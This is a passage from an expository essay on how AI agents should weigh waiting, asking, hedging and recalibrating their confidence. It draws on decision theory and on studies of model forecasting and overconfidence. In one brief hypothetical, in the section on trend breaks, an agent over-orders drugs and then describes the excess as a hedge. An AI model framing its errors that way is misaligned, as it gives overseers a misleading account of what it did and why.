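| 90% | 3.5 | 2.7 | switch |
| 95% | 4.25 | 2.85 | switch |

When an agent is 80% confident that a change will come, waiting hedges against its own prediction, because it gives up 2 if the change comes and saves 10 if it does not. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain. Here, if p is the probability of the change, the expected loss from deferring is 2p and the expected saving is 10(1 − p), so waiting is better when p is below about 83%.

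The return of 15 does not affect that threshold, as long as switching late is still worthwhile. If the return were 20, a needless switch and a missed change would each cost 10, so an agent that had to decide now or never should switch if the probability of a change is above 50%. An agent that could wait should still wait if the probability is below 83%, because it could catch the change later at a cost of only 2.

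Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, made this argument about preserving the environment. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the three ingredients it needs: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out for an owner who decides now, and again later, whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, and the owner learns the later benefits of developing (D) and preserving (P) before the second decision. An owner who preserves the land now can choose the better use later, which is worth

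E[max(D, P)],

where E means the average over what the owner might learn. An analyst who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages at the start credits the owner with only

max(E[D], E[P]).

The average value of choosing after the news arrives is never smaller than the value of the choice with the better average beforehand. The difference is the *option value* of preserving the land, also known as quasi-option value. Suppose development will be worth 10, and preservation will be worth 0 or 18 with equal chances. Preservation averages 9, so an analyst who compares averages values the later choice at 10. But an owner who can wait for the news will get 10 half the time and 18 the other half, an average of 14, so the option value is 4. This is true even if the owner doesn't dislike risk. Fisher admits that he, like generations of cost-benefit analysts, has used the averages.

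*Metis AI* (2026) argues that AI systems built to maximise expected value will systematically underweight option value because they treat a decision as a single calculation. This is a fair criticism of an agent that models only today's choice. But Fisher's owner also maximises expected value, and gets the option value right by including the later choice in the calculation.

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applies the same reasoning to firms. A firm that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price. In an example from Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building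 now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the flexibility is worth $86. If the firm had to build now or never, it should build now. It should also build now if the factory cost less than $642, because the lost year of sales would then outweigh the benefit of waiting.

Pindyck also shows that selling widgets in advance at a fixed price would not remove the firm's reason to wait. Those sales would protect the firm from a fall in the price, but building now would still be worth $300, less than waiting.

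Fisher considered the environmental and investment versions of option value formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. The environmental version measures the value of learning, given that the agent holds back, and the investment version measures the net value of holding back. In the switching example, at 90% confidence, an agent that waited would gain 2.7 with the news and 1.7 without it, so the news is worth 1. But switching now is worth 3.5, so the net value of holding back is zero. A positive option value in the environmental sense is therefore not enough to justify waiting.

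*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) studies a firm that can choose when to invest in a project whose value changes unpredictably. It finds that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. For example, this ratio applies to a risk-neutral firm when the interest rate is 4%, the project's value has no upward or downward trend, and its yearly changes have a standard deviation of 20%. If the firm could always recover its investment, waiting would have no value.

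### When to pay for a test or ask a person

Besides waiting, an agent can learn by running a test or asking someone. The *value of information* is the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. The agent should seek the information when this value outweighs all the downsides of getting it, including delay and the use of other people's time.

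Suppose, in the switching example, that a manager already knows whether the change will come and can answer at once. An agent that asks will switch only if the change is coming, so it gains 5p on average, before any deduction for asking. At 80% confidence that is 4, compared with 2.4 for waiting, so the answer is worth 1.6. Below 83% confidence, the agent would otherwise wait, and asking avoids the delay, so the answer is worth 2p. Above 83%, it would otherwise switch, and asking may avoid a wasted switch, so the answer is worth 10(1 − p). If the deduction for asking is 1, the agent should wait below 50% confidence, ask between 50% and 90%, and switch without asking above 90%.

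The answer is worth most at 83% confidence, where switching and waiting are equally good. It is worth less at 50%, even though the agent is least sure there what will happen. Its value also depends on how reliable it is. At 80% confidence, an answer from a manager who is right 90% of the time is worth about 1.2, but one from a manager who is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent should wait whatever the manager says.

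If information is free, an agent should generally take it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that making a free observation before choosing cannot lower expected utility, the average value of the outcomes to the agent. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey and to Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published hers in 1931. An agent that looks first can take the best action for each result, or still take the action it would have chosen without looking, so its average cannot be lower. It is higher unless a single action is best for every result. The same inequality underlies option value.

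The theorem concerns averages, so a free tip can still mislead on a particular day. It also has conditions, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, examine closely:

- The observation must cost nothing in money, time or lost opportunities.
- Looking must not change the facts that determine how well each action turns out.
- The agent must revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action.

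Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts a case from earlier work in which a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the novel's villain is. The information is free, but it spoils the novel.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, in which looking at evidence can make a bet worse because observers cannot tell exactly what they have learned. In their example, a clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and an observer can judge the hand's position only to within one position on either side. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer now thinks an even number more likely, although 53 is odd. Looking makes the observer favour the wrong answer wherever the hand points, so someone about to bet on odd or even would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge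 that philosophers dispute this account of perception.

Answering an agent's questions usually takes a person some effort. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents weigh the expected gain from each question against the effort it demanded of the user. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions were burdensome. They criticise the common practice of asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, because that level needs retuning for each task.

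Agents also have to choose what to ask about. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent must make a plan when only a person knows some of the facts. It measures the value of each hidden fact by the *regret* that not knowing it can cause, meaning the shortfall from the best available result. A fact that would not change the plan is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is about it. A missing cost can likewise be worth asking about, if the agent notices it is missing.

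While the person is busy, an agent may be able to do useful work. In a case study in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent must find the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time, but nobody has told it the deadline. It can search documents for the deadline, or extract the current quotes and compute the full cost of each, which it needs to do anyway. With such work to do, the agent loses less time by waiting for an answer. It still has to ask early enough to get the answer before taking an irreversible step that the answer would change.

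### When waiting is the irreversible choice

The case for waiting assumes that the agent can still act afterwards. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, a delay counts as an option only if the company has a credible right to act later, its possible loss is limited, and it still has a real decision to make. Pindyck notes that a firm sometimes cannot wait long, for example when a patent or mineral lease is about to expire, or when a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

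In the earlier example, a clinic should order a reserve of an old drug even though its agent is 95% sure that nobody will need it. Suppose the manufacturer stops selling the drug tonight. If the agent waits, the clinic will have no reserve, and its expected cost will be 2.5 instead of 0.95. Buying the reserve hedges against the prediction being wrong, while waiting is a bet that it is right, even though waiting may feel more cautious.

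Waiting is worth less when an offer might disappear. If the opportunity in the switching example has a 50% chance of vanishing while the agent waits, waiting is worth 1.5p instead of 3p, and the agent should switch at once if p is above 74%, rather than 83%. If the opportunity is certain to vanish, the threshold returns to 67%. McDonald and Siegel found that a chance of the project suddenly becoming worthless acts like a higher interest rate. In the example with a 4% interest rate, an 8% yearly chance of such a loss would lower the required ratio of benefits to cost from 2 to 1.5.

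When a fault spreads, acting now may be better than waiting. Suppose an agent suspects that a software update is corrupting a clinic's patient records, and it can wait for a report that will settle the question. Pausing the update does 10 units of harm, whether the agent does it now or later. If the fault is real, the first hour of delay adds 2 units of harm, and each further hour adds twice as much as the one before. As in the switching example, the agent should pause the update now if the probability of a fault exceeds 10/(10 + the harm added by waiting).

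| Time until the report arrives | Damage added if the fault is real | Pause now if the probability of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 83% |
| 2 hours | 6 | 63% |
| 3 hours | 14 | 42% |
| 5 hours | 62 | 14% |

If the report is five hours away, an agent that is 80% sure the records are fine should still pause the update. The clinic can resume the update if the pause proves unnecessary, but it cannot undo five hours of damage.

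Often some choices expire while others stay open. In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the expected gain from making the open choices later, with better information, with the largest loss that delay could cause. If the gain is at least as large as the loss, the agent can postpone those choices and decide only whether to take the ones about to expire.

In a simulation of stock ordering with two suppliers, the cheaper supplier stopped taking orders before the demand forecast improved, while the more expensive one stayed open. When late orders from the more expensive supplier carried no surcharge, the agent lost nothing by waiting for the better forecast. Once the surcharge exceeded about 0.54 per unit, the best policy in some situations was to order from that supplier early. The researchers then trained two agents, one that always deferred these orders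 and one that could place them early when their analysis had not ruled it out. The agent that always deferred earned more on average at surcharges of 0 and 0.5, but less at 1 and at every higher surcharge tested.

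## When an agent should doubt its own confidence

The clinic's threshold is about 98%, so an agent that is 99% sure nobody will need the old drug should not order the reserve. But the agent could be wrong about how reliable it is, so it might treat its 99% as 95% to be safe and order the reserve. Whether this adjustment makes sense depends on whether the 99% already accounts for the agent's doubt about its own reliability.

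### The double-counting argument

The case against extra doubt has two premises. One is that a coherent agent's probability already includes its doubts about its model. An agent is *coherent* if its probabilities obey the laws of probability, and by those laws the overall probability of an event is an average over the possible models, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Suppose the agent gives 90% to a model in which patients need the drug in 0.5% of months, and 10% to one in which they need it in 5.5%. Its probability of need is

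0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%.

An agent with no doubts about the first model would have put the chance at 0.5%, so the doubt has already doubled the figure.

The other premise is that the expected cost of a single decision depends only on this overall probability. Going without the reserve costs 0.25 on average under the first model and 2.75 under the second. Weighting these costs by 90% and 10% gives 0.5, the same figure an agent would calculate if it were certain that the chance was 1%.

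If both premises hold, an agent that raises its estimate from 1% to 5% because its model might be wrong counts the same doubt twice, and then orders a reserve that is not worth its cost.

The argument is valid, and it also applies to amounts. Suppose demand for a drug has a standard deviation of 20, and the agent's uncertainty about the mean has a standard deviation of 15. The combined standard deviation is 25 (the square root of 20² + 15²). If a missing pack costs nine times as much as a surplus one, including the uncertainty about the mean raises the right order from 126 packs to 132. Once the agent has widened its forecast this way, it has no reason to add another margin for the same uncertainty.

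The spread around a probability still matters for learning. If a patient needs the drug, an agent that was certain the chance of need is 1% stays at 1%. An agent that was split between the two models above raises its probability for the worse model from 10% to 55% and its estimate of next month's chance of need to about 3.3%, so it should start ordering the reserve. Finding out in advance which model is right would save the second agent 0.18 a month on average and the first nothing. Spread can also change the choice under decision rules other than minimizing expected cost, such as those that use a set of probabilities.

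### When a stated 99% deserves less

The first premise is the weak one for a language model, because the number it reports is text generated in answer to a question, and nothing guarantees that this number averages over every possibility the model can describe. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gives an extreme example from Brazil's hyperinflation of 1985–1989. While forecasting, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but it followed the trend anyway, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Discounting such a forecast adds doubt that the reported number left out. Researchers have also offered models contracts to test whether they act on the numbers they report, which is a separate question.

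A record of past errors is a better guide to the size of the discount than a general feeling of modesty. Suppose the clinic finds that events to which its agent gave 99% happened 95% of the time. This is new evidence about the agent's errors, so even a coherent agent should revise its probability. Since 95% is below the clinic's threshold, the agent should order the reserve again. After this correction, the double-counting argument applies to any further discount.

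Forecasters call this *recalibration*. The simplest method groups past forecasts by stated probability and replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its group. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve to all the past forecasts, so the correction at each probability uses evidence from the whole record. One version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. To correct 99% (odds of 99 to 1) to 95% (19 to 1), the constant is ln 19 / ln 99, or 0.64. With this correction, the agent has to report 99.8% before its corrected confidence passes the clinic's threshold of 98%.

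The record must be long enough to separate overconfidence from bad luck. An agent whose 99% confidence was accurate would still miss at least one forecast in 20 about 18% of the time, but it would miss five or more in 100 only about once in 300 tries. The clinic can combine a short record with its initial trust in the agent. Suppose it gives the agent's 99% the same weight as a record of 100 forecasts with one miss. Then 20 new forecasts with one miss bring the estimated risk to 2/120, or 1.7%, and the agent should still skip the reserve. A hundred new forecasts with five misses bring it to 6/200, or 3%, and the agent should order the reserve. Confirming that the agent's confidence is justified takes a longer record. If the true miss rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no misses would fall below 5% only after 149 forecasts.

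### Picking the best-looking plan

An agent that compares many plans has reason to doubt its estimate of the best one, even before it has a track record. Every estimate contains some error, and the plan with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because of an error in its favour. Smith and Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006, and revised some of their figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). If ten plans are equally good and the errors are independent, unbiased and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan's estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes a textbook passage that gives 0.85 for three plans and about 2 for thirty.

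The same thing happens with probabilities. If an agent compares ten plans that each have a 90% chance of working, and its errors in estimating the log odds have a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best will typically appear about 98% likely to work. The agent might then skip a backup that it needs.

The bias shrinks when plans really differ in value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three plans with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring plans differed by one standard deviation of the error, the agent picked the best plan 73% of the time and overestimated its choice by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. When they differed by two standard deviations, the agent picked the best plan 92% of the time and overestimated its choice by 0.21.

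Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what the agent already knew about such plans. Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the agent's estimates add errors with a standard deviation of 4. True differences between plans then account for 9/25, or 36%, of the variance in the estimates, so the agent should keep only 36% of each estimate's distance from 10. Among ten plans, the one with the highest estimate will appear to be worth 17.7 on average but will really be worth about 12.8. An agent that took the 17.7 at face value would choose that plan over a safe option worth 15.

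When some estimates are more reliable than others, the correction can also change which plan ranks first. A reader's comment under the essay describes ten boxes of coins. One has a reliable label of 50, and the other nine have noisy labels, the highest being 60. Each of the nine holds 45 coins, so the box labelled 60 holds fewer than the box labelled 50.

This does not refute the double-counting argument. Smith and Winkler explain that the original estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the agent choosing a plan knows only the estimates. The optimizer's curse affects agents that don't first work out the expected value of each plan given everything they know. A coherent agent would already have done this, so choosing the plan with the highest expected value would not lead to disappointment on average.

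Several readers of the essay objected that the remedy depends on a prior judgement that may itself be wrong. A *hierarchical* analysis partly answers this by estimating the average and spread of true values from the whole group of plans. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. Such an analysis does little for an agent with only one or two plans to compare.

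### How well models forecast world events

On questions about the world, the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as very good human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and a lead that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result.

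These scores measure overall accuracy, of which calibration is only one part. They also measure complete systems. Most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate them and keep them within a minimum and maximum, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. So the results do not justify trusting an unadjusted forecast from the underlying model.

*FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) measures calibration separately from other parts of forecasting accuracy. Four models forecast about 150 prediction-market questions using web search results saved while the questions were open. Each forecast's score was the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better and a constant 50% scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, and the market scored 0.176. The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its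 *resolution*, the ability to give different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. In the cases where models trailed the market badly, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. An agent that is well calibrated but has low resolution needs better information more than it needs to be less confident.

The average also hides a badly miscalibrated model. Events that Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. A road authority that grits when the forecast probability is above 12.5% would have left its roads untreated on those forecasts.

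Tao and colleagues excluded questions that the market priced below 10% or above 90%, so their results provide little evidence about extreme confidence. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) included such questions. Seven of the ten models it tested beat the market on near toss-ups, but all ten did worse than the market when its price was below 10% or above 90%, with squared errors 1.7 to 2.7 times as large. These ratios exaggerate the practical difference, because a confident market's errors are usually small, and the paper gives no margins of error. But a hedging decision with a threshold of 2% depends on probabilities this extreme.

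### How well agents predict their own success

Agents are much worse at judging their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. In another version, the researchers instructed the second agent to look for bugs first.

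| Model | True success rate | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Errors of this size change decisions. Suppose a needless human review of a patch costs 1, and accepting a faulty patch costs 2 more than reviewing it. The company should then review any patch whose chance of failure is above one third. It would accept the patch if it relied on GPT's average prediction after the work, which puts the chance of failure at 27%. But the true rate is 65%, so the company should review it.

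Reading the finished code did not help the agents tell good patches from bad ones. After reading it, GPT gave a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure 58% of the time, compared with 62% before starting work and 50% for guessing. The other two models also did better before starting, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes the agent more confident and distracts it from the difficulty of the task.

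Recalibration can remove the average error here without solving this second problem. Platt scaling cut GPT's calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.42 to 0.01. But a correction that preserves the order of the estimates cannot improve how well they separate successes from failures, so the corrected figures will mostly stay near 35%. The company would know that it should review nearly everything, but not which patches need review most. Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for bad patches, which is more useful, but that difference could be due to chance.

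Asking several models would not have been a safe check either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The contrast with world events is only suggestive, because newer models have since replaced these three, coding may not be typical, and no single experiment measured both kinds of forecast on the same models. But the contrast is large enough that a good record of forecasting world events should not count as evidence that an agent can judge its own plans.

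### When growth breaks off

More capable models do not always need less correction. Merrill and colleagues tested forecasts on FBSim, a benchmark built from games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. Each model read a description of a game in progress and forecast quantities such as a player's treasury at later turns, giving five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. More capable models made better forecasts for the nearest turns (a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and forecast quality) but worse ones for the most distant turns (−0.42). The reversal came from the 90th percentile, which more capable models raised to follow past growth. When the growth stopped, that percentile lay far above the outcome. The 10th percentile showed no such reversal.

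Many features of a game could produce this, so the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure made them fall. The models saw 60 steps of the rise as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models again did worse (−0.62), but they did better (+0.61) in a control with linear growth and the same kind of drop. So the effect requires accelerating growth followed by a break in the trend, and a sudden drop alone is not enough to cause it.

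The pattern also appeared in data on COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation, though the researchers chose those cases because the trend had broken. Their measles data avoid this problem by covering every usable season in US states from 1928 to 1962. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Their higher 90th percentiles tracked severe outbreaks better but were too high in ordinary seasons, which were far more common.

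If an agent with this fault ordered drugs at the 90th percentile of demand, as in the earlier clinic example, it would order far too much during an outbreak that was about to end. It could then describe the excess as a hedge.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. A reminder that the trend "may or may not continue" made little difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Naming the country and start date reversed the effect for COVID-19, perhaps because the models' training data covered the course of the pandemic. Naming the setting made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about those episodes.

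### Matching the correction to the record

A record of past forecasts justifies correcting a new one only when both come from the same model, answer the same kind of question, look a similar distance ahead and have a similar level of confidence. A record without comparable forecasts can miss the fault. In FBSim, more capable models did better on yes/no questions about the same games (+0.45), so an operator who kept only yes/no forecasts would have concluded that the strongest model needed the least correction. A record of the measles forecasts that stopped at two weeks would mislead an operator in the same way.

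A cap on extreme forecasts, like those the winning Metaculus bots use, protects a forecaster from very bad scores. But an agent that can never report more than 97% will order the clinic's reserve every month, because it can never reach the 98% threshold for skipping it. A cap is justified for decisions only if the agent's forecasts above the cap have come true no more often than the capped probability.

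Rare conditions are the hardest case because ordinary ones dominate almost any record. Suppose an agent made 1,000 forecasts at 99% confidence. Of these, 980 fell in ordinary months and had a miss rate of 1%, while 20 fell in months when a supplier was changing its products and had a miss rate of 30%. The overall miss rate is about 1.6%, which is below the clinic's threshold, so an agent that adjusted its confidence to match the whole record would never order the reserve. In the 20 unusual months, going without the reserve costs 15 on average, against 0.7 with it. The same problem can affect human forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which crowd forecasts were well calibrated overall but biased in some very important areas.

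If the agent can recognise the unusual months in advance, the clinic should keep a separate record for them. Only 20 cases give a rough correction, but a miss rate near 30% is so far above 2% that the decision is clear. A curve fitted to ordinary months will still produce a corrected probability for a kind of change that has never happened before, but the record contains no such cases to support it.

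## Decision rules for a forecast that may be wrong

When an agent has no record of similar cases, several probabilities may fit what it knows about equally well. The agent can then follow a *robust rule*, which means choosing an action that is good enough across a set of these probabilities. Following a robust rule can lead the agent to hedge at 99% confidence when the threshold rule would not. The hardest part is deciding how large the set should be.

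### Risk and ambiguity

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Anyone who draws the colour they bet on wins $100. Most people did not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred to draw from the urn with the known ratio. No probabilities can explain this, because someone who prefers the known urn for both colours should think red and black are each less than 50% likely in the other urn, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

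When the odds are known, as in the first urn, the uncertainty is called *risk*. Ellsberg used *ambiguity* for a property of the information behind a probability, which depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is and how consistent it is. Two agents can both report 50% even though one has far better evidence for it.

A second example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". In each pair, a yellow ball pays the same under either bet, so by Savage's *sure-thing principle* that payoff should not affect the choice. These people seem to favour the bets whose chances they know (1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow").

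Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, though he cites a nearly identical experiment by Chipman with similar results. He was impressed that many thoughtful people kept their choices after he pointed out the conflict. Savage himself was one of them when Ellsberg last asked him.

Ellsberg proposed a rule that would produce such choices. In terms of costs, an agent scores each action by

ρ × (expected cost at its best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (highest expected cost at any reasonable probability),

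where ρ, between 0 and 1, is its confidence in the estimate, and it takes the action with the lowest score. Suppose the clinic's agent puts the chance that a patient will need the old drug at 1% but considers anything from 0.5% to 5% reasonable. Going without the reserve costs 0.5 at the best estimate and 2.5 at worst, while ordering it costs about 0.99 either way. The agent should order the reserve if ρ is below about 75%.

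He also anticipated the double-counting argument, imagining a defender of Savage's axioms who objects that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities. His cautious decision-maker replies that the estimate rests on very little evidence, and that the rule leads to actions whose results depend less on which probability is right and are not much worse if the estimate is good. This reply does not refute the argument for a coherent agent, which has a single probability it is willing to act on, but it is stronger for an agent that cannot say why it reported 1% rather than 3%.

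As Ellsberg himself pointed out, the rule favours familiar courses of action because their odds are better known, and may do so even when they are quite dangerous. Suppose the clinic's present supplier fails to deliver in 10% of months, and the agent thinks a new one would fail in 5%, with a reasonable range of 2% to 20%. If ρ is one half, the new supplier scores 12.5%, so the agent stays with the old one. This preference resembles present-anchoring but responds to evidence. If a trial narrows the range to between 2% and 12%, the score falls to 8.5% and the agent should switch, whereas an anchored agent might still stay.

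### Judging actions by their worst outcomes

An agent can also ignore probabilities. Under *maximin*, it picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome costs 1 with the reserve and 50 without it, so the agent orders the reserve even when it is 99% confident that it won't need it. It would also order the reserve if the chance of need were one in a billion. It would be paying 1 a month to avoid an expected loss of 0.00000005, which is extreme over-hedging.

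Maximin also depends on which outcomes someone has thought to list. If a colleague points out that thieves might steal the reserve, at a cost of 60, the agent drops the reserve, however unlikely the theft.

Under *minimax regret*, the agent picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an action's result and the best available one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, attribute this rule to Savage and trace the minimax-loss form of maximin to the statistician Abraham Wald. In the clinic's case, maximin and minimax regret agree because the best action has zero loss whether or not a patient needs the drug, so each action's regret equals its loss.

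Maximin and minimax regret can recommend different choices when protection does little good. Suppose a supply interruption would cost the clinic 100 without extra stock and 98 with it, and extra stock costs 10 if no interruption comes. A maximin agent buys the stock because 98 is less than 100. A minimax regret agent does not, because buying risks a regret of 10 and not buying risks a regret of only 2. Not buying seems more sensible, since the stock would save only 2 even in an interruption.

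But regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the clinic could also transfer its patients in advance, which costs 80 if supply is interrupted and 30 if it is not. The largest regret is now 18 with the extra stock, 20 with no precaution and 30 with the transfer. Adding the transfer option means the agent switches to buying the stock, even though it does not choose the transfer. Ellsberg noted that choices based on regret can violate the requirement that an agent rank its options consistently.

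### Using a set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule keeps probabilities but uses a set of them. Under *maxmin expected utility*, the agent works out each action's expected result under every probability in the set, and picks the action whose lowest expected result is highest. For costs, it picks the action a that minimises

max over P in C of E_P[cost of a],

where C is the set and E_P is the average under probability P. If the set runs from a chance of need of p₁ to a higher one of p₂, the reserve does worst at p₁ and going without does worst at p₂. The agent orders the reserve when 1 − p₁ is less than 50 × p₂.

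If the probability ranges from 0.5% to 1.5%, the worst expected cost is 0.995 with the reserve and 0.75 without it, so the agent doesn't order the reserve. If the range extends to 2.5%, the worst expected cost without the reserve rises to 1.25, while the worst with it stays at 0.995, so the agent orders it. The rule is the same as minimizing expected cost when the range contains a single probability, and the same as maximin when it covers every probability from 0 to 1.

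Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derived the rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. One condition concerns hedging and requires an agent that is indifferent between two bets to like a mixture of them at least as much as either. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, a $100 bet on either red or black might have no chance of winning, but $50 on each pays $50 for certain. An agent that doubts the ratio gains from this mixture, while an expected-utility agent that values money in proportion to its amount does not. Another condition, weaker than the usual one, is that mixing two bets with the same sure payment must not reverse the agent's preference between them. Together with four other ordinary conditions, these imply that the agent behaves as though it had a utility function and one particular set of probabilities.

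The theorem does not justify the choice of probabilities in the set, though much depends on that choice. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes an action that is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set from one that is at least as good only in the worst case. With a range of 0.5% to 2.5%, the reserve passes only the weaker, worst-case test, since it is more expensive at any probability below 2%. An agent could usefully report which test its choice passed, because a manager who would have used a narrower range has no reason to accept an action that passes only the weaker test.

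### How large the set should be

One way to define a set is to start from the forecast and include everything close enough to it. The usual measure of distance is *relative entropy*. For an event with forecast probability p and an alternative probability q, it is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

in units called nats. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they separate.

The clinic's threshold of 1/51 is 0.0036 nats from the forecast of 1%, so any set with a larger limit contains a probability at which the reserve has the lower expected cost. An agent that judges each action at that action's own worst probability needs a slightly larger set before it chooses the reserve. At a limit of about 0.0039 nats, the chance of need ranges from 0.26% to 1.99%, and both actions have a worst expected cost of about 1. Above that limit, the agent chooses the reserve.

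These distances are tiny. Relative entropy is the average evidence per observation against the forecast if the alternative is true. If the real chance of need were 2%, the clinic would need about 765 months of records, more than 60 years, before the expected evidence for 2% over 1% reached 20 to 1. Ten years of records therefore give a clinic no statistical grounds for excluding 2%. If a hospital group has 10,000 comparable months of records and they support the 1% forecast, it should leave 2% out of the set and skip the reserve.

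Anderson, Hansen and Sargent use this idea in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* to decide how much model error a decision-maker should fear, given the available data. Kasa similarly limits pessimism by having agents hedge only against models that could plausibly have produced the data. The size of the set is then based on evidence, but someone still has to choose the standard of proof. If the standard were 100 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, the clinic would need nearly 1,180 months of data. For a new kind of change, there may be no comparable months.

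Operations researchers use the name *distributionally robust optimisation* for minimising the highest expected cost over a set of distributions. Suppose the agent trusts its forecast of mean demand (100 packs) and standard deviation (20) but not the bell-shaped curve. The order that minimises the highest expected cost over every distribution with that mean and standard deviation is

mean + (standard deviation/2) × (√(c_u/c_o) − √(c_o/c_u)),

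where c_u is the cost of a missing pack and c_o the cost of a surplus one. When a missing pack costs nine times as much as a surplus one, this gives 127 packs, against 126 with the normal curve. When it costs 99 times as much, the robust order is 198 and the normal one 147. Doubt about the shape of the distribution hardly matters at moderate cost ratios, but at extreme ones the order depends on rare cases about which the agent knows least.

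### An opponent who pays to distort the forecast

*Robust control* reaches similar decisions by way of a game. The agent in Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, has one model, which it regards as an approximation. It imagines an opponent who changes the probabilities to make its action turn out badly. In one version the opponent may go up to a fixed relative entropy, which yields a set like the one above. In the other, the *penalty form*, the opponent may go as far as it likes but pays a price θ for each nat. The agent then judges an action by

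max over Q of {E_Q[loss] − θ × relative entropy of Q from P},

where P is its own model and Q the opponent's distorted version.

The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(loss/θ) and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Let Z be the total before rescaling, which is E_P[exp(loss/θ)]. For every outcome, ln(Q/P) is then loss/θ − ln Z. Substituting this into the expression above cancels the loss, and what remains is

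θ × ln E_P[exp(loss/θ)].

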